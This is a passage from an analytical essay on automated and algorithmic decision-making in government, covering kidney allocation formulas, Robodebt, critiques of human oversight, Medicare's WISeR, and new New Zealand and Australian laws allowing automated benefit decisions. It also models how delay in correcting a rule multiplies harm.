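There is very little evidence that these records have changed decisions. The OECD article argues that earlier openness could have reduced the harm from Britain's 2020 exam-grading algorithm, but it gives no example of an ATRS record that led a department to change or drop a tool. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* lists a March 2026 evaluation of how the records affected public understanding and trust, but does not give its findings. Even a good result would not show that any decision had improved. In Allegheny County, publication made a detailed audit possible, but there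 is no sign that the county changed the household rule in response.

### Kidneys and years of life

In American kidney allocation, people argued about a formula before anyone used it. Roughly 90,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, far more than dead donors can supply. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which works under federal contract, writes the rules for who is offered each kidney. Until 2014 the rules mainly favoured those who had waited longest, so a much older patient could receive a kidney that could have worked for decades while a young patient received one that would soon wear out.

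A committee of the network spent about ten years on a replacement. Its early proposal relied on a measure called life years from transplant, which in simplified form is

years expected with the transplant − 0.8 × years expected on dialysis.

The 0.8 reflects the judgement that a year on dialysis is worth less than a year with a working kidney. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 30 years with a transplant and 15 without, and a 65-year-old would live 12 years with one and 5 without. The younger patient scores 18 and the older one 8. But the transplant multiplies the older patient's remaining life by 2.4 and only doubles the younger patient's, so ranking by proportional gain would put the older patient first.

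The committee published its ideas and discussed them at public meetings in 2007 and 2009. Critics objected on behalf of older patients, who would nearly always score lower because they had fewer years left to gain. Some doctors also doubted that survival forecasts were accurate enough to rank individuals. A defender of the measure could reply that everybody is young before they are old, so favouring the young gives each person a better chance of a full life. This argument is serious, but it does little to help a 65-year-old who has already waited for years under the old rules.

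The committee dropped the measure. In 2011 it suggested matching most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but dropped that too after federal officials raised concerns about age-discrimination law. The network's board approved a compromise in 2013 that took effect in December 2014. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of adult candidates likely to live longest after a transplant. Waiting time still matters most for many of the others, and it now counts from the start of dialysis even if a patient joined the list later. The 20% figure limited how far expected survival could override waiting time, and the survival data did not determine where to set it.

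Older patients still lost something, and simulations published before the rule took effect estimated how much. In 2014, Ajay Israni and colleagues projected that the typical transplanted kidney would work for 9.07 years, up from 8.82, but that transplants would fall by 4.1% among people aged 50 to 64 and by 2.7% among those aged 65 or over. Critics could therefore argue about whether the extra years of kidney function justified the loss.

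The process was still incomplete, because everybody was debating the allocation rule and not the formula that laboratories used to estimate kidney function. Patients who have not started dialysis begin to earn waiting time when a blood test shows that their kidney function has fallen far enough. Many laboratories used a formula that adjusted the result upwards for Black patients, so they began to earn waiting time later. The network banned race-based formulas for this purpose in 2022 and later told hospitals to correct past waiting times. By March 2024, more than 14,000 Black candidates had received an average of about two extra years of credit, the Associated Press reported.

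The network has also been developing a system called continuous distribution, which would replace fixed categories such as the top 20% with a single weighted score. It introduced this system for lungs in March 2023. For kidneys, it asked patients, doctors and the public in 2022 to compare the importance of different factors. The committee then prioritized reducing the number of donated kidneys that go untransplanted, and the new kidney score was still in development in 2025.

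David Robinson tells the history of the 2014 rule in his book *Voices in the Code* (2022). Medical professionals dominated much of the discussion, and few people have the time to follow a dispute for a decade. But the public could see the alternatives and their likely effects while the committee could still change its mind. The British and Canadian records, by contrast, usually appear after a department has built its tool.

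### Objections to keeping records

The most obvious objection is the time this takes. According to the British guidance, most teams need three to five hours to write an ATRS record once they have the information. At five hours each, records for all 409 Canadian systems would take 2,045 hours, or a little over a year's work for one person. Measuring the effect of each choice takes much longer, because somebody has to run the model again under the alternatives. Agencies should therefore measure the effects of only the few choices that move the most money or affect the most people. A sensitivity analysis can help identify these choices, and a short note is enough for the others.

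Publishing a formula can also help people game it. An Australian care applicant who knows that a husband's help lowers her funding has a reason not to mention him. British guidance recommends giving less technical detail in such cases instead of withholding the whole record. The Australian government could leave out the exact weight and still explain why it counts a husband's help, what alternatives it considered and who approved the rule. Publication can also make assessments more accurate, because an applicant who learns that unmet needs count may describe hers more fully.

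The AQuA Book lets departments leave a model off their published list if listing it might change people's behaviour. It also exempts models for policy still under development, which protects ministers' private discussions but can prevent public comment when it would be most useful. A department could keep the draft private and publish the record for consultation before using the model.

Suppliers may claim that a record would reveal trade secrets, but a buyer can usually describe the target variable, the threshold and the reasons for them without revealing the code or exact weights, which may deserve protection. Under the British policy, public bodies are to state their expectations when they invite bids, while suppliers still have a strong reason to agree. Canada advises departments to check, before they buy a system, whether the licence would stop them from examining or testing it.

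The hardest objection to answer is that most people will never read the records in a government register, and a longer template could make this worse. An agency can put the important choice where people already look, as Britain's budget forecasters do when they print the headroom without the fuel-duty rises beside the official figure. A child-welfare screener needs one line on the screen explaining that the label depends on the highest-scoring child. An applicant needs the reason for a funding rule in the decision letter, while there is still time to ask for a review. The responsible official should also have to sign the record before the model is used, so that at least one person who can change the choice has read it.

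## What changes when AI systems decide faster

An official who reads a record and disagrees with a choice still needs time to change it, and the system keeps applying the choice until then. A simple model shows how much that delay matters:

people affected = decisions per day × share affected by the choice × days until somebody corrects it

Suppose a benefits office makes 50 decisions a day, a disputed rule changes the result in 10% of them, and the office takes 300 days to correct the rule. By then, the rule has changed the result for 1,500 people. If the office uses software to make 5,000 decisions a day, it has to correct the rule within three days to keep the total at 1,500.

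The model treats the delay as fixed, but a busier system can produce complaints sooner. Suppose 2% of the people affected complain at once, and the office starts to investigate after 30 complaints. It reaches that number when the rule has affected 1,500 people, whether this takes 300 days or three. The lawyers, the minister and the supplier then need 60 days to agree on a change.

| People affected | 50 decisions a day | 5,000 decisions a day |
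|---|---|---|
| Before the office notices | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| During the 60 days of correction | 300 | 30,000 |
| Total | 1,800 | 31,500 |

In this example, almost all the extra harm comes after the first warning.

The model leaves out how badly the rule hurts each person, and it counts people who gain from the rule along with those who lose. It also stops counting once the office corrects the rule for new cases, although earlier applicants may still be waiting for their money. An office that receives 50 claims a day can't make 5,000 decisions a day for long, however fast its software is. The number of decisions rises most when a government uses software to seek out cases, for example by searching old records for overpayments.

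### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, searched for overpaid welfare benefits. Its software spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. But entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight. A student might earn A$26,000 in half the year and truthfully report no income while on benefits in the other half. The software would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight and treat A$13,000 as unreported. She would then have to find old payslips to disprove the resulting debt.

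The scheme affected hundreds of thousands of people, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. A royal commission found in 2023 that the averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act (IDM, *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*). The law already specified how to measure income, so using averages was mainly a legal error. Making people disprove their debts was closer to a policy choice, since it determined who would lose out when records were missing.

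Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, nearly five years later. Under the model, all the harm came from the delay in acting, because officials had their first warning before the software affected anybody. The calculation was ordinary division and needed no AI.

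American agencies have had similar failures. Michigan's unemployment system accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and an audit found that 93% of its flags were wrong, according to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*. The article also describes cases from Indiana and Arkansas and says that each came to light only years later, through litigation. Because it is an opinion piece about notorious failures, it can't show how often agencies correct such systems quickly.

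### Choices that spread and outlast their models

A harsh caseworker affects only their own clients, and a colleague may be more generous, but a rule in software can take effect in every office on the same day. Robodebt applied its rule nationally, and widely used hospital software applied its choice to predict spending wherever it was used. A statute is just as uniform, but legislators have had a chance to debate it. If many agencies come to use the same few language models, they may also share weightings that none of them chose, which is plausible but still conjecture.

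A system's results can also become data for the next system, as do the child removals influenced by Allegheny County's risk score. It is reasonable to guess that errors will also spread through chains of separate AI systems. They would then be harder to eliminate, because correcting the first system would leave copies of its results in all the others.

Auditors may find that the model they studied is no longer in use, as happened in Allegheny County. Developers revised that statistical model every few years, but suppliers often replace language models within months, so an 18-month audit could easily describe one that nobody uses any more. An agency can limit the problem by keeping a set of test cases and running every new version on them before it switches. If an auditor finds that the old version treated some group badly, the agency can add test cases from that group.

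### Human review under time pressure

Governments usually respond to worries about automation by promising that a person will check the results. Ten reviewers who each work seven hours a day can spend 84 minutes on each case if they receive 50 cases a day, but only about 50 seconds if they receive 5,000. Reviews can also be rushed without AI, as the early contract reviews at Veterans Affairs showed.

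*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents, and is the most thorough criticism of the promise of human oversight.

| What the policy does | Number of documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | An official who approves everything unread satisfies the wording |
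| Insists on human discretion | 14 | People often follow bad advice and reject good advice |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | None of the documents defines "meaningful" |

Green cites London police who used live facial recognition and believed its matches about three times as often as they were correct. American judges erred the other way, often overriding recommendations to release defendants, and some studies found that they were harsher towards Black defendants than towards White defendants with the same score. He concludes that oversight rules create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

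Other evidence is more favourable to human judgement. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, and results from the later Colorado trial also supported leaving decisions to staff. The Colorado teams discussed families in a morning meeting, whereas a police officer watching a live camera may have seconds to decide. Time may explain part of the difference, but neither study tested this by varying how much time people had.

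An agency short of time could review a random sample carefully instead of glancing at every case. If it makes 5,000 decisions a day, a daily sample of 50 is almost certain to include someone affected by a rule that changes 10% of decisions. If the rule changes one decision in 1,000, the sample will include an affected person about once every 20 days, and the rule will affect about 100 people in that time.

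But the reviewer also has to recognise the problem. Reviewers can often spot an error in a single case, such as a small contract listed at $34 million, but they usually can't spot a policy choice that way. If Allegheny County labels a household "high risk" because of one teenager's score, the label is correct under the county's rule, and a screener who checks it will find nothing wrong. Even with unlimited time, reviewers who look at one case at a time could miss a choice that affects every case.

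Green proposes doing the main check before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. It would have to publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until it had passed a democratic review. The work of such a review does not grow with the number of decisions, so it suits fast systems better. However, suppliers update their models often, and a slow approval process could delay corrections. An agency could reasonably seek new approval only for changes to the target variable, the thresholds and the defaults, and allow technical updates that do not change the results on the test cases.

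### Medicare's contractors and Britain's benefit reviews

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people and some disabled people, introduced a programme called WISeR in six states on 1 January 2026. Contractors use AI to help screen certain services that doctors have ordered, either before treatment or before payment. The contractors receive a share of the savings from the services they refuse, according to The Contrarian. Medicare officials have said that a licensed clinician will make the final decision on every refusal.

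Medicare loses money on useless and fraudulent treatment, and a contractor on a flat fee would have little reason to look for it. Paying contractors from savings gives them a reason, but refusing a needed treatment saves as much as refusing a useless one. Suppose a contractor earns $500 per refusal but loses the fee if the patient appeals successfully, and one in ten wrongly refused patients does. Ten wrong refusals then earn $4,500. To make wrong refusals unprofitable, Medicare would have to add a penalty of more than $4,500 for each successful appeal. The size of that penalty is a policy choice about how bad a wrong refusal is. A clinician employed by the contractor would work under the same incentive to refuse.

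In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency*. Staff decide what happens to each claim, but the model influences which claims they review. The department says its reviews as a whole have saved £1.7 billion, but that figure doesn't measure the new model's effect.

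The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of the reviews identify a payment error. This is the best argument for the trial, because a more accurate model could spare many people a stressful review. But the group warns that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. A model trained on the resulting reviews could repeat the pattern.

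The department keeps some of the criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. Its most senior official, Sarah Healey, said it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. "Performing" could mean finding more errors per review, recovering more money, or disturbing fewer people whose claims are correct, and a different model could be best on each measure. The department could publish which measure it uses without helping anyone cheat.

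American states face federal penalties if they make too many payment errors in their food-stamp programmes, so they have a financial reason to hurry. Marketplace reports that they are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to check applications.

### New Zealand's default for silence

New Zealand passed a law on automated benefit decisions on 29 May 2026. Crimp explains in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* that Parliament debated it under urgency and so skipped the committee stage, where the public can comment. The law received royal assent on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026).

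The law lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to "make any decision" under specified provisions, with safeguards, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, promises in *Modernising our processes* (2026) to automate only decisions that follow set criteria and need no discretion, from 1 July. It says it will not use generative AI, will tell people when software has made a decision about them, and will have a person carry out any review. Because the law allows more than the ministry plans to do, a later government could probably automate more decisions without a new vote.

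Louise Upston, the minister responsible, said in the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them straightforward, and argued that automation would reduce delays, errors and unnecessary debts. The argument is strong for simple cases, since a family waiting for a correct payment gains nothing if a person types in the same figures.

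A rule that needs no discretion can still contain a policy choice. Twenty-five working days before a dependent child turns 18, the ministry will write to the caregiver to ask whether the child is still in education and financially dependent. If the caregiver does not provide this information, the system will automatically exclude the child from the caregiver's payments. The ministry could instead continue the payments for a month while someone phones the caregiver. It would then spend money on children who have left school, but the chosen default reduces payments to families who missed a letter. The government is accurate in saying that the law does not change eligibility, but the default still affects who gets paid.

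The Public Service Association, the union that represents many of the ministry's staff, warns that job cuts have left too few people to monitor automated decisions. Its *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts mean* (2026) cites an earlier law change that led the ministry to wrongly suspend some benefits. People processed that change by hand, so it is evidence about haste and staffing more than about software. The union also argues that automation could repeat such a mistake on a larger scale, which follows from the volume model.

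### Australia's disability law

Australia has gone further and now lets the agency that runs its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, use computers to accept or reject claims for payment and to approve some support plans. Parliament passed the changes on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed them the next day, according to the scheme's website, NDIS (2026). The minister can add other kinds of decision later.

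iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the bill also covered "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion or making an evaluative judgement. New Zealand's ministry says it will leave such decisions to people. Ed Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, said the bill had weak safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review.

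During the debate, the government added requirements that the agency publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and that the new law be independently reviewed in 2029 (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). Seven days' notice lets people learn about a new system but leaves little time to change it. The scheme had 774,456 participants in March 2026 (Parliamentary Library, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026), so a rule that affected 1% of them would reach more than 7,700 people. If complaints and appeals didn't expose a problem with the rule, those people might have to wait for the 2029 review to find it.

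A later amendment requires the agency to tell participants that a debt exists and why, and to give them 28 days to respond before it decides whether to recover the money, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). Under Robodebt, people also received letters inviting replies, so this rule's value will depend on whether someone with the power to drop a debt reads the responses. The agency must at least explain how and why it decided to recover the money, which gives participants an explanation they can challenge.

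Australia still has no general law on automated decisions by government. The Attorney-General's Department finished consulting the public on a framework in January 2025, but by November 2026 it had not said when it would publish a draft, according to Tin Tức. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require risk assessments, explanations, a public register and a human override for high-risk systems, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). In early November, her bill and the bill to restore the aged-care override were both still before the House of Representatives.

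The public often can't tell which agencies use automated decision systems. The Australian information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. IDM describes one agency that said it did not use AI without human oversight, although other evidence showed that it calculated fees automatically. Both can be true if the fee calculator is not AI. Robodebt would not have counted as AI either, so a disclosure rule that covers only AI would miss systems like it.

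### Faster checks and faster corrections

Speed can also shorten the delay in the volume model. Before launching a rule, an agency could run it and several alternatives on last year's cases to see who would gain or lose under each. The AI tests of published studies suggest that such reruns can be inexpensive. The agency could then correct any bad default it finds before anyone is affected.

AI could also search old code for rules that no law supports. Finding all of Colorado's incorrect benefit rules by hand would have been slow. The idea is promising because AI agents have reproduced a published study from its code, but research code is much smaller and tidier than a benefits system. Before relying on the AI, an agency would have to plant errors in the code and test how many it found.

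Corrections can be faster too. An agency has to retrain a thousand caseworkers to change their habits, and their old files may not show which cases to reopen. With software, it can change the rule for everybody in a day and recalculate past decisions, provided it kept the data and the old version of the rule. But correcting a debt does not undo the harm to somebody who borrowed money to pay it.

Robodebt shows that computing seldom causes the delay in correcting an automated rule, since the government could have switched off income averaging at any time. To benefit from fast correction, an agency therefore needs an official with the authority to suspend a rule as soon as a credible warning arrives, and a way to handle cases while the rule is suspended.

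An agency can also use the model to decide how fast to start. Suppose it needs 60 days after the first warning to change a rule that affects 10% of results, and it will accept at most 1,500 people being affected in that time. It can then make up to 250 decisions a day. It could start at that pace and speed up once it has shown that it can correct a rule sooner. Starting slowly would make some people wait longer for their decisions, so the limit of 1,500 is itself a policy choice, and the agency should record it as one.
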